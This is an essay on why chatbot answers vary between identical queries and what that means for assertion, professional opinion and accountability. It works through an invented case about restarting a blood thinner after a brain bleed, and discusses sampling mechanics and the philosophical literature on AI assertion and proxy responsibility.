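# Varying AI answers and the professional ideal of a single considered opinion

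## What a professional opinion commits its author to, and how a model produces an answer

People who consult a doctor or a lawyer expect an opinion that the professional has thought through and will stand behind. Large language models, the systems that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer many of the same questions, but chance partly determines each answer. A model asked the same question twice in the same words can give opposite recommendations. Ideas such as assertion and honesty developed around human speakers, who usually give one answer and remember it. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether and how those ideas apply when the answer varies, and about what a model's answer should commit anyone to.

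### One patient, twenty answers

In an invented case, a 74-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. She took a blood thinner (an anticoagulant) to prevent this, but three months ago she had a bleed in the brain and her doctors stopped the drug. She types her history into a chatbot and asks whether to restart the drug. Suppose someone then sends her exact message 20 times, each time in a new conversation, and gets 14 answers to restart and 6 to wait.

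*Resampling* means putting the identical question to the same model again and letting it generate a fresh answer. *Stability* is the share of repeated answers that reach the most common conclusion, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. Now let two patients with the same history send the same message once each. They get opposite advice if the first draws "restart" and the second "wait", which has probability 0.7 × 0.3, or if it happens the other way round, which has the same probability. Together:

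2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

So 42% of such pairs get opposite advice, 49% both hear "restart" and 9% both hear "wait". With two possible conclusions and stability *s*, the share of pairs who get opposite advice is 2*s*(1 − *s*), which is still 18% at 90% stability. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of stability. A result of 14 out of 20 fits an underlying share from about 48% to 85%, at 95% confidence. Stability is also different from accuracy, since a model that always recommended restarting could always be wrong.

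The woman's question is hard for doctors too. *Multidisciplinary Expert Guidance for the Management of Severe Bleeding on Oral Anticoagulation* (Mithoowani, Bungard and colleagues, 2024) puts the yearly risk of a clot-caused stroke in atrial fibrillation at about 5% without an anticoagulant, and estimates that the drugs cut it by about 65%. It also reports that roughly half of patients who bleed inside the skull while taking these drugs die. The trial PRESTIGE-AF randomly assigned 319 people who had survived a bleed inside the skull to a newer anticoagulant or to none. *Not All Brain Bleeds Are Equal* (Abdul Rehman, Zeeshan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, per 100 patients followed for a year, the trial found 0.83 clot-caused strokes with the drug and 8.60 without it, but 5.00 new brain bleeds with the drug and 0.82 without it.

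Counting events alone favours restarting, which avoids about eight strokes for every four extra bleeds. But a stroke and a bleed are not equally harmful, and the count averages over very different patients. Abdul Rehman and colleagues argue that the decision should start from the cause of the first bleed, which a brain scan can help to establish, though they concede that no trial has yet validated this approach. A careful doctor could advise this woman either way, so the 6 minority answers are not obvious mistakes that better training would remove.

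### What the professions expect of an opinion

A *considered opinion* is one judgment that a professional has reached by reasoning about the case and is prepared to defend. In American law, the main statement of the duty to give one is Rule 2.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly every state has adopted in some version. Under the Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules*, which reproduce Rule 2.1, a lawyer "shall exercise independent professional judgment and render candid advice". The official comment entitles the client to "straightforward advice expressing the lawyer's honest assessment". According to the comment, when experts' recommendations conflict, as they do in the woman's case, good advice often consists of recommending one course, so a lawyer who only lists the positions has not done enough.

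Michels (2010), in *Lawyer Independence*, offers the fullest reading of the rule. He divides it into independence, professional judgment and candour. Independence protects against servility, the temptation to tell paying clients what they hope to hear. Professional judgment has a procedural part, enough inquiry into the facts and the law, and a substantive part, analysis by methods the profession accepts rather than the lawyer's own idiosyncratic "take". Michels would bar the lawyer from giving an opinion if the client withholds facts the lawyer needs, and would have the lawyer qualify the conclusion if there is a genuine risk that a court would disagree.

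Michels is so strict because a private consultation has no opposing lawyer to attack a one-sided argument, as there would be in court, so the accuracy of the advice depends on how the lawyer formed it. But he is proposing a standard, and he admits that courts have hardly ever applied the rule. It is better evidence of what the profession thinks an opinion ought to be than of what happens to lawyers who fall short.

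The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, sets similar duties in more practical terms in *Good medical practice* (2023). Doctors must base any treatment they propose on an assessment of the particular patient and on their own clinical judgment of what is likely to work. They may prescribe only when they know enough about the patient's health. They must be willing to explain their recommendations, and if a patient comes to harm, they should put matters right where they can, apologise, and explain what happened.

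The GMC's *Decision making and consent* requires a doctor who recommends one option to give reasons and describe the reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing. A doctor who cannot answer a question must explain whether they lack the knowledge or the matter is inherently uncertain. A considered opinion can therefore include doubts, as in "I would restart, because your stroke risk is high; waiting is also reasonable, and the trials are small." The profession also does not expect all its members to agree, since the GMC obliges doctors to respect a patient's right to a second opinion.

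This ideal bundles together four things that usually travel as one:

1. **Reasoning.** The opinion came from thinking about this case.
2. **Unity.** It is one opinion, even if a qualified one.
3. **Repeatability.** Its author, asked again with nothing new to consider, would give it again.
4. **Answerability.** Its author answers for it if it turns out badly or someone questions it.

The rules support reasoning and answerability explicitly, and unity fairly clearly, but none of these duties obliges a professional to give the same answer when asked again. People expect repeatability anyway, probably because it seems to follow from reasoning. If the facts and the accepted methods led the doctor to "restart" on Monday, the same facts and methods ought to lead there on Tuesday. A doctor who switched overnight with no new information would make the patient wonder whether Monday's reasoning had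 really determined the answer. Much human consistency can also be explained more simply. Doctors remember what they told a patient, and the GMC expects them to write it down, so a doctor who gives the same advice twice may just have looked at the notes.

Even among humans, advice can have some of these four features without the others. A printed dosing table gives the same answer every time but contains no reasoning about any particular patient. A junior doctor who passes on a consultant's advice gives a single, reasoned opinion, but the consultant mainly answers for it. A doctor at the end of a long shift may reason about the case, reach one view and take full responsibility for it, yet might have reached a different view that morning. Professionals vary, and researchers have measured how often.

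The separation is wider with the model. Each of the 20 answers may contain a page of reasoning about the woman's own history, and each ends in one recommendation. But the 20 answers are split between two recommendations, and about three in ten new conversations would produce the less common one. People dispute whether anyone is answerable for any of these answers. Resampling therefore shows directly that the answers lack repeatability, but showing that they also lack reasoning, unity or answerability takes further argument.

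### Assertion and commitment

Philosophers of language call answerability "commitment" and tie it to assertion, the act of claiming that something is the case. In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili (2024) holds that a speaker asserts something by uttering an expression with that content, presenting the content as true, and taking on a commitment to it.

Marsili divides that commitment into two parts. The first is accountability, which means that other people may criticise the speaker if the claim is false. Here he follows the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who compared asserting to signing a contract, except that the penalties for a false assertion are mostly informal, such as a damaged reputation. The second is discursive responsibility, a duty to respond when someone legitimately challenges the claim. The speaker has to give reasons for it, defer to the person it came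 from, or take it back.

A guess shows what the second part adds. Suppose a friend tells the woman, "I guess restarting is safer for you." She can ask what makes the friend think so. But if she asks, "Do you really know that?", the friend can say no, it was only a guess. A doctor who has told her flatly that restarting is safer can't answer that way. A speaker can also take on one part without the other. In Marsili's example, a man at a work dinner bets aloud that two absent colleagues are in bed together, although he knows they have innocent reasons to be away. He need not prove a mere bet, yet people may blame him for it when the truth comes out. A debater in a contest, by contrast, has to defend the assigned thesis, but nobody may blame her if it is false.

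"You should restart" is advice, not a report of fact, but it rests on assertions, chiefly that for this patient the danger of a stroke outweighs the danger of another bleed. Those assertions can be false, and a speaker can defend or withdraw them.

Commitment is also distinct from honesty. Marsili notes that neither accountability nor discursive responsibility by itself obliges a speaker to be sincere. He relies on the philosopher John MacFarlane's distinction between upstream norms, which govern what a person may assert, and downstream norms, which govern what the person owes afterwards. Honesty is an upstream norm because it concerns whether speakers say what they believe. Varying answers cause trouble for both kinds of norm. When 14 answers go one way and 6 go the other, it is unclear which belief they would express, which is an upstream problem. It is also unclear who owes the defence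 or the retraction, which is a downstream one.

A definition of assertion written for people, who each have their own body, also doesn't settle how many speakers, if any, gave the 20 answers. This matters because Marsili accepts that people who have asserted something should not later contradict it. If a single speaker gave all 20 answers, that speaker has contradicted itself and ought to withdraw either the 14 or the 6. If each conversation has its own speaker, or if no conversation has one, nobody has contradicted anything.

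The difficulty hardly shows within a single conversation. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, observe that advanced chatbots respond to challenges much as human speakers do, by defending and explaining what they said, seldom contradicting the previous message, and withdrawing claims that turn out to be unsupported. They do not infer from this behaviour alone that chatbots really assert things. It matters more to the patient that this behaviour does not extend across conversations. If she is told "restart" and asks why, she is likely to get a competent case for restarting, while another patient with the same history who is told "wait" is likely to get a competent case for waiting.

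### How a model produces an answer

A language model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, including the user's question, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. The procedure has no separate step for choosing a recommendation before the writing starts.

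*Temperature* is a setting that controls how random each draw is. The software raises every probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose an answer has reached the words "on balance I would advise you to", and only two continuations are possible, "restart" at 60% and "wait" at 40%. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the software squares them, giving 0.36 and 0.16, and after rescaling "restart" has 69%. At 2 it takes their square roots, and "restart" drops to 55%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the more likely word approaches 100%, so a setting of 0 means always choosing the most likely token. In practice, even this does not guarantee identical answers.

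In a real answer, the draw that matters may come long before the recommendation. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such draws in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They went through a finished answer token by token. Wherever another token had at least a 5% chance, they substituted it, let the model complete the text 30 times, and checked whether the final answers shifted. Their simplest example is the question of who Britain's head of state is. If the model's working begins by giving the current year as 2021, it answers Queen Elizabeth; if it gives 2024, it answers King Charles.

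In one of their physics questions, the correct acceleration was 8.9 metres per second squared. At the first digit, the model gave 9 a probability of 54% and 8 a probability of 29%, and it answered 9.8. Always choosing the most likely digit there would have produced the wrong answer more consistently.

How common such forks are depended heavily on the task. Bigelow and colleagues found no abrupt shifts in their coin-flip puzzles, but at least one in 43% of questions from a broad academic exam and in 63% of puzzles about joining the last letters of names. They tested one old model on 30 questions per task, so their results show that forks exist but are weak evidence of how often they occur in current systems. A reader cannot spot a fork because a finished answer can look settled even when the outcome was very uncertain at the start. In one question about a film actress, the correct name was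 the most likely final answer until some 34 tokens in, when the model wrote a different actress's name and the probability shifted abruptly to that wrong answer. The model's confidence was only about 40% when measured at the first token but close to 100% at the last, because by then the earlier text had all but determined the rest.

Bigelow and colleagues contrast this with human speech. A person who says "hole" instead of "hotel" while telling a story corrects the slip and goes on about the hotel, whereas a model may continue with a story about a hole. They suggest that people usually have a plan before they speak, but allow that a model with hidden working might be different.

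Many newer models do write out such working, a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Chance still affects the answer, but through the reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, a job applicant's CV and asked for a yes or no on an interview, 100 times per prompt. On eight prompts the answers split, with an average of 46% "yes". They had picked the model for its variability, so the figure doesn't show how often models' answers vary in general. They then generated 500 chains of thought for each version of the CV, regenerated the rest of each chain from each sentence, and measured how much each kind of sentence moved the decision. Sentences describing the applicant as overqualified, for example, pushed strongly towards "no". The woman's case could easily work the same way, with the model leaning towards restarting if its chain happened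 to dwell early on the stroke she might have, or towards waiting if it dwelt on the bleed she did have.

Some sentences in a model's reasoning affect its answer more than others. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a test that ran two small reasoning models 100 times from each sentence of a solution. Accuracy jumped or fell at certain sentences, mostly those that organised the approach rather than those that carried out a calculation. When Macar and colleagues removed a sentence that laid out a plan, the model often wrote the same idea again later, and the researchers had to intervene repeatedly to keep it out. An early draw can therefore steer a whole chain of reasoning, but the effects of many early draws disappear as the model continues.

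### Four ways an answer can change

Random sampling is only one reason why a second answer may differ from the first. The others are easy to confuse with it, because in each case the user sees the advice change from "restart" to "wait".

| Cause | What differs from the first asking | What could justify a new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Only the random draws | Nothing: the facts, the words and the model are the same |
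| Rewording | The text of the question | A relevant fact that the new wording brings in |
| Pushback | The conversation now includes the user's objection | A sound objection, but not mere insistence |
| New model version | The model itself | Better knowledge or better reasoning |

A model and its input together determine the probability of each possible answer. Resampling draws another answer using the same probabilities. Rewording and pushback change the input, and a new version changes the model, so all three change the probabilities. If a chatbot searches the web or stores notes on earlier conversations, its input can also change without the user typing anything new. This report groups such changes with rewording.

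We can't tell these causes apart from a single pair of answers. If the woman rephrases her question and the advice flips, the new phrasing may be responsible, but 42% of pairs would have disagreed without it. We can find out by asking many times with each wording and comparing how often each answer appears. Macar and colleagues did this with exam questions, asking a model each one 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They kept the 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. In the woman's case, 14 "restart" answers out of 20 with one wording and 13 out of 20 with another would be no evidence that the wording matters, but a drop to 4 out of 20 would be strong evidence that it does.

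Researchers often also use "resampling" to mean cutting off a chain of thought partway and regenerating the rest, which has become the standard way to study how the steps affect the outcome, according to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026). The sense that matters to a patient or client is asking the model the whole question again and having it generate a new answer from the start.

That sense is the subject here because professional ethics already addresses the other three. Michels's warning against servility applies to an adviser who gives way to a client's insistence, and Marsili's duty to defend or retract applies to one who gives way to a good objection. The GMC tells doctors to keep up to date and to listen to the patient, so their advice may properly change after a new trial, or after the patient mentions a detail only on the second telling. In each of these cases a doctor who switched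 from "restart" to "wait" could tell the patient why, but there is no such reason for the difference between the 14 answers and the 6.

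## The view that nobody stands behind a sampled answer

One response to the 14 answers and the 6 is to deny that anybody gave them. If a chatbot's output isn't an assertion, the chatbot hasn't contradicted itself, and its output is neither a candid opinion nor a lie. The people who build, sell and use chatbots would still have duties of honesty, but we would judge the output as we judge a barometer's readings, by its accuracy and reliability. Several philosophers argue that chatbots don't assert anything, though hardly any of them base the claim on the variation in answers.

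### Speakers with something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for anything that can assert. Its outputs must have a *descriptive function*, meaning that they exist to tell people how things are. The agents it deals with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. The outputs of a model trained only to predict text have no descriptive function, since it might continue the woman's message with more symptoms as readily as with advice. If developers then train it to be correct or to keep to its sources, Butlin and Viebahn accept that its outputs may acquire a descriptive function, but they hold that nobody can sanction it.

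Sanction in their sense, as Williams and Bayne set it out, has three conditions:

1. The people who deal with the speaker keep track of its credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right and how consistent it is. Training may also make it sensitive to people's judgments, since their ratings of its answers shape what it later produces. But Butlin and Viebahn see nothing that a chatbot loses when people stop believing it. They compare it to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People monitor its accuracy and it adjusts to their complaints, yet it seems odd to say that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it. They suggest that a system would probably have to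 be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, to have interests, and they find little reason to think that chatbots meet either condition.

Chatbots have improved enormously since the journal accepted Butlin and Viebahn's paper in April 2024, but this does little to weaken their argument, because even a far more accurate thermometer would have nothing at stake. A better objection is that some people have nothing at stake either. A doctor who gives her last opinion an hour before retiring may have no reputation left to protect, yet she still makes an assertion. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that their requirement concerns what kind of being the speaker is, and that the doctor is the kind that loss of trust can hurt.

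Most doctors would risk losing their colleagues' trust, and eventually their licence to practise, if they carelessly told the woman to restart her blood thinner. That risk gives her some reason to expect the doctor to be careful, even if she knows nothing about the doctor's record. The chatbot itself gives her no such reason. The company that runs it has a lot to lose, but that doesn't settle whether the company asserts what the chatbot outputs.

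*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on an internet forum, argues that model text has no thinker behind it who will consider an objection, look into it and come back with a correction. Its author wants people to stake some reputation on what they assert, so that others can learn whom to trust about what. Listeners should also be able to cross-examine them by asking what a term means, tracing a claim to the person it came from, and bringing together people who contradict each other until one of them gives way.

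The essay mainly criticizes people who publish model text as if someone had written it. The woman knows she is consulting a chatbot, so nobody deceives her in that way. The point about corrections does apply to her, though. A doctor who reads about a new trial next month can phone her, whereas her conversation with the chatbot usually ends with no follow-up.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues instead from what users owe to chatbots. The argument starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation as a cooperative activity. Cooperative speakers have what Almotahari calls *discursive respect*, which is a disposition to give proper weight to their partner's goal when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. Someone who asks a lost stranger at a station whether he needs help, then interrupts his reply with "I was just curious", lacks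 this respect. People who receive it within a joint activity must return it, or they are freeloading. So if chatbots had discursive respect for users, users would owe it to chatbots. But users don't owe it, since a user who closes the tab halfway through an answer owes nobody an apology. Almotahari concludes that chatbots lack discursive respect and cannot be cooperative speakers. On this view, they also cannot assert, if asserting means passing on knowledge as cooperative speakers do when they give their word.

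This conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because Almotahari reserves "assertion" for that one way of passing on knowledge. People may still learn from a reliable chatbot, roughly as macaques learn from one another's signals. The argument also depends heavily on the example of the closed tab. Almotahari exempts small children from having to return an adult's discursive respect, because the adult is so much more capable and carries most of the conversation. A defender of chatbots could claim the same exemption for users. Almotahari argues that we owe chatbots nothing because a snub can harm a person but not a present-day model. This reasoning is close to Butlin and Viebahn's third condition, and readers who doubt that a speaker needs something to lose will probably doubt both.

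Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a more radical denial in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They hold that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. On their account, the word "restart" in the chatbot's answer has no literal meaning, although a patient would read one into it.

### What chatbots can already do

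Chatbots, however, behave very much like speakers. Williams and Bayne give three reasons for taking chatbot assertion seriously. The first is that chatbots defend, explain and withdraw what they have said. The second is that people use them largely because their output is informative often enough. The third is that chatbots switch between modes, such as asking, warning and storytelling. People who complain that a chatbot has made up a court case assume that it presented the case as fact, since nobody complains about an invented case in a short story.

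Williams and Bayne then consider four objections from the literature and argue that each shows only a partial lack of what assertion requires. The understanding objection is that a system whose only contact with the world is text cannot grasp a word like "red". They reply that blind people grasp it in part, that many concepts depend little on the senses, and that leading systems now also process images and sound. The attitudes objection is that assertion requires a capacity for belief and intention. Williams and Bayne think models have internal states somewhat like beliefs, a claim that needs its own examination. The mentalizing objection is that a speaker must intend the hearer to form a belief partly by recognising that intention. Models' grasp of other minds looked brittle in the studies they cite, but a toddler's grasp is brittle too. The last objection concerns norms and includes Butlin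 and Viebahn's argument about sanction.

Williams and Bayne use the toddler as their model for a middle category, *proto-assertion*. Asked what she did today, a toddler says "Zoo!" She may not fully understand the word, has little idea of what her listener knows, and does not guard her credibility as adults do, but she is doing something close to what her older brother does when he says he went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne propose that the ability to assert develops bit by bit, as walking does, and that chatbots have some of its components, though a different set from a toddler's.

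This lets them answer the thermometer example. A thermometer has no stake in its credibility, but it also can't explain or defend a reading, or switch from reporting to joking. If it had those abilities, they say, it would be less obvious that it falls short even of proto-assertion. This reply weakens the example considerably, because Butlin and Viebahn need it to show that the missing stake matters, and the thermometer lacks nearly everything else too.

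The philosopher Fintan Mallory instead explains the resemblance to speech as a game of make-believe in which users treat the chatbot as a character who talks, much as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that, on this account, a chatbot is not deeply different from a calculator and is just a better prop for make-believe.

Recent evidence on whether models understand the norms of assertion is mixed, which fits the middle category. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences of the form "You should restart the drug, but I don't believe that." Both halves could be true, yet the whole sounds absurd because people who assert something present themselves as believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out this puzzle in 1942. Almost all the models ranked such sentences as people do, above plain contradictions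 and below ordinary sentences. They also accepted them much more often when the speaker, an invented pupil named Robin, was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. With reasoning switched on, the increase averaged 53 percentage points.

So the models can tell asserting from reciting. But Zheng and colleagues also asked each model what Robin could say, given her evidence and beliefs, and separately what her evidence and beliefs could be, given what she said. The two sets of answers were inconsistent, even though some models' written reasoning mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a fact about sentences without learning it as a requirement on speakers. The experiment tested how models judge Robin, so it leaves open how far they hold their own answers to the same norm.

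Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, would rather change the concept of assertion. They predict that anyone who applies the existing theories of assertion to machine learning will find them parochial, because the theories build in features that only humans happen to have. They propose abstracting from those features until some notion of "saying" fits the machines, guided by what would give the audience the most knowledge. They leave this work to others, partly because one of them doubts that assertion is a genuine category. Williams and Bayne think the project is unlikely to succeed, since someone would have to build the new theory and then show that it is better than the old ones. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes Cappelen and Dever's later and stronger "Whole Hog Thesis", according to which ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent on a par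 with humans.

With a looser concept, we could call each of the 20 answers an assertion, but still nobody would have to face the woman if the advice went wrong. Patients want a doctor's opinion partly because the doctor would have to face them. The concept of proto-assertion has the same gap. In Marsili's terms, chatbots do much of what discursive responsibility requires, because they give reasons and retract claims, but they bear no accountability. They resemble his debater, who must defend the thesis she has drawn but whom nobody may blame if it is false. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) allows for something similar in arguing that people really do converse with chatbots, whether or not chatbots assert things as humans do.

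### If the answer never changed

If the company stored the chatbot's first reply to every message and sent it to anyone who later typed the same words, the answers would be 100% stable. But the model would understand no more than before, form no more intentions, know no more about its reader, and have no more to lose. Users could still close the tab without apologizing. A working thermometer also gives a steady reading at a steady temperature, and no one concludes from this that it is asserting anything.

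The attitudes objection applies equally to a program that samples its answers and one that always takes the likeliest token. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that our concept of assertion involves deciding to say something that may or may not mirror what one believes. A random draw doesn't seem to be a decision in this sense, but neither is always taking the likeliest token. If a model does decide, it must do so somewhere in the computation that sets the probabilities, and that computation is the same at every temperature.

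Storing the answer would not help with retraction either. If a user persuades the chatbot to withdraw a claim, the next patient would still get the stored text with the mistake in it, because the chatbot has no memory between conversations.

If these objections are sound, engineers cannot turn an output into an opinion by making it repeatable. Variation by itself also doesn't prove that chatbots fail to assert, because a doctor who says "restart" on Monday and "wait" on Tuesday has made two assertions and owes an explanation. But we usually infer from a single statement what the speaker would say if asked again, and variation makes that inference less reliable. In the woman's case, it would fail 42% of the time. Poibeau's *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* is unusual in this literature for counting unstable claims, alongside false ones, among the problems that should direct attention to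 commitment and accountability.

### The judge who tossed a coin

Variation might still matter if it makes the advice arbitrary. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) liken models to James Michael Shull, a Virginia judge who, they write, settled a hard custody case with a coin toss and lost his post. The court's opinion, *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull* (Keenan, 2007), gives a more complicated account, in which two parents could not agree who should have the better part of a divided holiday with their children, and Shull twice tossed a coin in open court to decide it. He said he had wanted to encourage them to settle the matter themselves, and that neither had objected.

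The coin toss was one of three violations, across two cases, for which the Supreme Court of Virginia removed the judge. In the other case, he twice made a woman lower her trousers in the courtroom so that he could inspect a wound, although he knew of her history of mental illness and she had no lawyer. He also telephoned a hospital about the disputed facts without involving the parties. Justice Keenan's opinion treats that hearing as the worse of the two, so the case does not show that a judge would be removed for a coin toss alone.

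It does show why the court objected to tossing coins. A toss suggests that courts decide serious matters "without regard to the evidence or applicable law", which demeans the litigants and damages public trust. A coin toss both introduces chance and leaves out reasons, and the lack of reasons seems to cause most of the harm. A judge who always favoured the parent whose surname came first in the alphabet would leave nothing to chance, but would disregard the evidence as completely as Shull did. Many courts, by contrast, assign cases to judges by lot. Chance may then affect who wins, but the judge still has to decide the case on the evidence.

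Models' contradictory answers usually come with reasons. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked several models the same legal questions many times, using cases that had divided judges. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. One question depended on whether a state had restricted commercial speech more than it needed to. In answers favoring the state, the reasoning was that the restriction was narrow enough, and in the others, that it was too broad. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme do not report how many pairs the expert read, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

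An answer's reasoning could be sound and still have no effect on its conclusion. One can test for that by changing the evidence, because a fair coin lands heads half the time whatever the facts of the case. Suppose the woman adds that a scan has shown the kind of bleed that tends to recur, and the number of "restart" answers falls from 14 in 20 to 3. Her facts are then affecting the answers, and the comparison with Shull mostly fails. If the number stays at 14, the chatbot is in effect tossing a weighted coin, whatever reasons it writes.

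Even a chatbot that passes this test shares a little of Shull's fault. The 14 answers give reasons why a stroke is the greater danger to her, and the 6 give reasons why another bleed is. None of them explains why she received one weighing of the risks while another patient with the same history received the other, because chance alone decided that. The two parents at least saw the coin toss, whereas the woman reads an argument that appears to settle the question and doesn't know that chance selected it. If chatbots assert nothing, they cannot be guilty of concealing the role of chance, and the blame falls on whoever presents their output as advice.

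### Material to check

Under this view, people would treat a model's output as material to check, never as an opinion. Suppose the woman's single answer is "restart". She would ignore the recommendation and check the claims that support it. If one claim is that newer anticoagulants sharply reduce strokes in patients like her, she or her doctor can compare it with the PRESTIGE-AF trial, which did find far fewer strokes with the drug. They would then notice if the answer left out the extra brain bleeds the trial also found. They can also see whether it included a question about what caused her first bleed.

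The final weighing is harder to check. The owner of a doubtful thermometer can compare it with a good one, but nobody has a reliable answer to whether this woman should restart. People might come to trust a chatbot as an instrument if it has a good record on questions where the right answer eventually becomes known. It has no such record on her question, so a doctor has to do the weighing and take responsibility for it.

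On these terms, resampling is useful for finding considerations. The six answers in favour of waiting may include a risk that is missing from the other 14, and the patient can take both sets of considerations to her appointment. Counting the answers as votes would wrongly treat them as 20 opinions. The same standard applies to the doctor, who may use the chatbot to find trials or objections but must not paste its recommendation into a letter without working through the case.

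This asks a lot of patients. Someone who can check an answer about anticoagulants had little need to ask, and someone with no doctor to take it to must decide alone from a list of considerations. Chatbots that write "I would restart" also invite people to read the output as an opinion. Developers who took the standard seriously would have their chatbots set out the case for each course, with sources, without recommending one. Under the American lawyers' rule, an adviser who did only that would often have failed the client. Defenders of this view can accept the comparison because they don't consider the chatbot an adviser.

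## The view that a company or supervising professional must stand behind the answer

Even if a chatbot cannot take responsibility for its advice, it might speak on behalf of someone who can. A *proxy assertion* is an assertion that one party makes through another, as a company does through a spokesperson. On this view, the woman who asks about her blood thinner receives a real assertion from the company that runs the chatbot, or from a doctor who has checked the answer and passed it on. That party would owe her reasons for the advice, and a correction or some redress if it is false.

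### Speaking through someone else

The philosopher Philip Nickel proposed this account of machine speech in 2013. As Williams and Bayne retell his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. She does the talking, but the father makes the request and is responsible for it. Nickel puts computers in the daughter's place. He thinks it absurd to hold a machine to a promise or an assertion, and concludes that ultimate responsibility lies with persons or companies, "or with nobody at all". His account therefore allows that nobody may stand behind some of what a machine outputs.

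In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, the computational linguist David Schlangen (2022) concludes that organisations must take responsibility for the "commitments" their systems appear to make, because the systems cannot "suffer the consequences". He distinguishes conforming to a norm from taking part in it. A system trained to caption photographs of tigers with "there is a tiger" conforms to a norm of English. A person who says the same words also accepts that she ought to be right, so if a friend objects that the animal has spots and must be a leopard, she owes him a reply. The captioning system can't reply, so the objection has to go to someone else.

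Chatbots have since become good at replying to objections, but they still suffer no consequences, so that part of the argument holds. It shows only that companies ought to be responsible for the output, not that they assert it. A dog's owner is likewise responsible for a bite, though it was the dog that bit. A company that is merely responsible for "restart" may owe compensation if the advice does harm, but we can ask whether the company was sincere only if it asserts "restart".

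Williams and Bayne doubt that the company asserts anything. The daughter's request belongs to her father because he had decided what he wanted before she left the house. Likewise, a recorded "Please mind the gap" belongs to the railway, and a text message that a phone reads aloud belongs to the brother who sent it. But nobody decided to tell this woman to restart her drug. Williams and Bayne do discuss one system with a clearer principal (the party on whose behalf a proxy speaks). In this example, from the philosophers Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever it issues. The account then covers only organisations that have endorsed all of their system's output, however.

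Williams and Bayne also borrow a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script asserts nothing herself, but a spokesperson who chooses her own words makes an assertion about what her employer thinks, and people can blame her if she gets it wrong. A chatbot has no script to read. If it is more like the spokesperson, it must itself be able to make assertions, which the proxy account was supposed to make unnecessary.

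### An answer nobody at the company saw

The comparison to a spokesperson is less convincing once answers vary. If every answer is the company's assertion, the company has advised 14 people to restart and 6 to wait, even though the facts were identical. If two press officers at a hospital contradicted each other, the hospital would have to say which of them was right. The company can't do that, because it has never formed an opinion about this patient for the chatbot to report.

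People can still bind themselves to things they have not seen. Suppose the father had given his daughter a signed blank cheque and told her to buy whatever she liked. He would owe the shopkeeper for the flour even though he didn't choose it. A company could accept what Marsili calls accountability in the same way, by agreeing in advance to take the blame for false answers. It would have more trouble with discursive responsibility, the duty to give reasons or retract. Its staff could make a case for restarting, but they could make an equally good case for waiting, and neither would be the reason the woman got her answer. Retraction is more practical, because a company that keeps its conversation logs could write to everyone who was told to wait once it found out that waiting was wrong.

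The philosopher Guido Löhr objects to the proxy account for a different reason. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, he starts from the fact that assertions create duties to particular people. Someone who assures a friend that a bank opens on Sundays is answerable to that friend, not to the public, for being right and having had good grounds. Löhr imagines "Alexa 2.0", a home assistant that keeps learning from its owner. If the owner orders chocolate and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology. Amazon also answers for a defective device or a racist outburst. But if Alexa gives the wrong time for a film, or leaves the oven off and the dinner cold, the owner complains to Alexa, and Alexa apologises. Löhr thinks a complaint to Amazon would be misplaced in these cases because the device is working as advertised and still has to learn.

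Löhr argues that people cannot help treating a chatbot's output as statements and promises, and therefore holding the chatbot itself responsible for them, although it seems incapable of bearing that responsibility. He calls this a *speech act responsibility gap*. He would rather broaden the concept of responsibility to cover some chatbots than conclude that they do not speak.

This is plausible as a description of how people talk to chatbots, but it excuses the company only if the assistant changes after the sale. Löhr takes the point from Andreas Matthias, who in 2004 described a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control this, because the lift had altered its own program. By contrast, the 14 answers and the 6 all came from one unchanged model. The company can't predict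 which answer the woman will get, but it can learn beforehand, by resampling, that about three in ten patients like her will be told to "wait". Its choices about training and temperature produced that figure.

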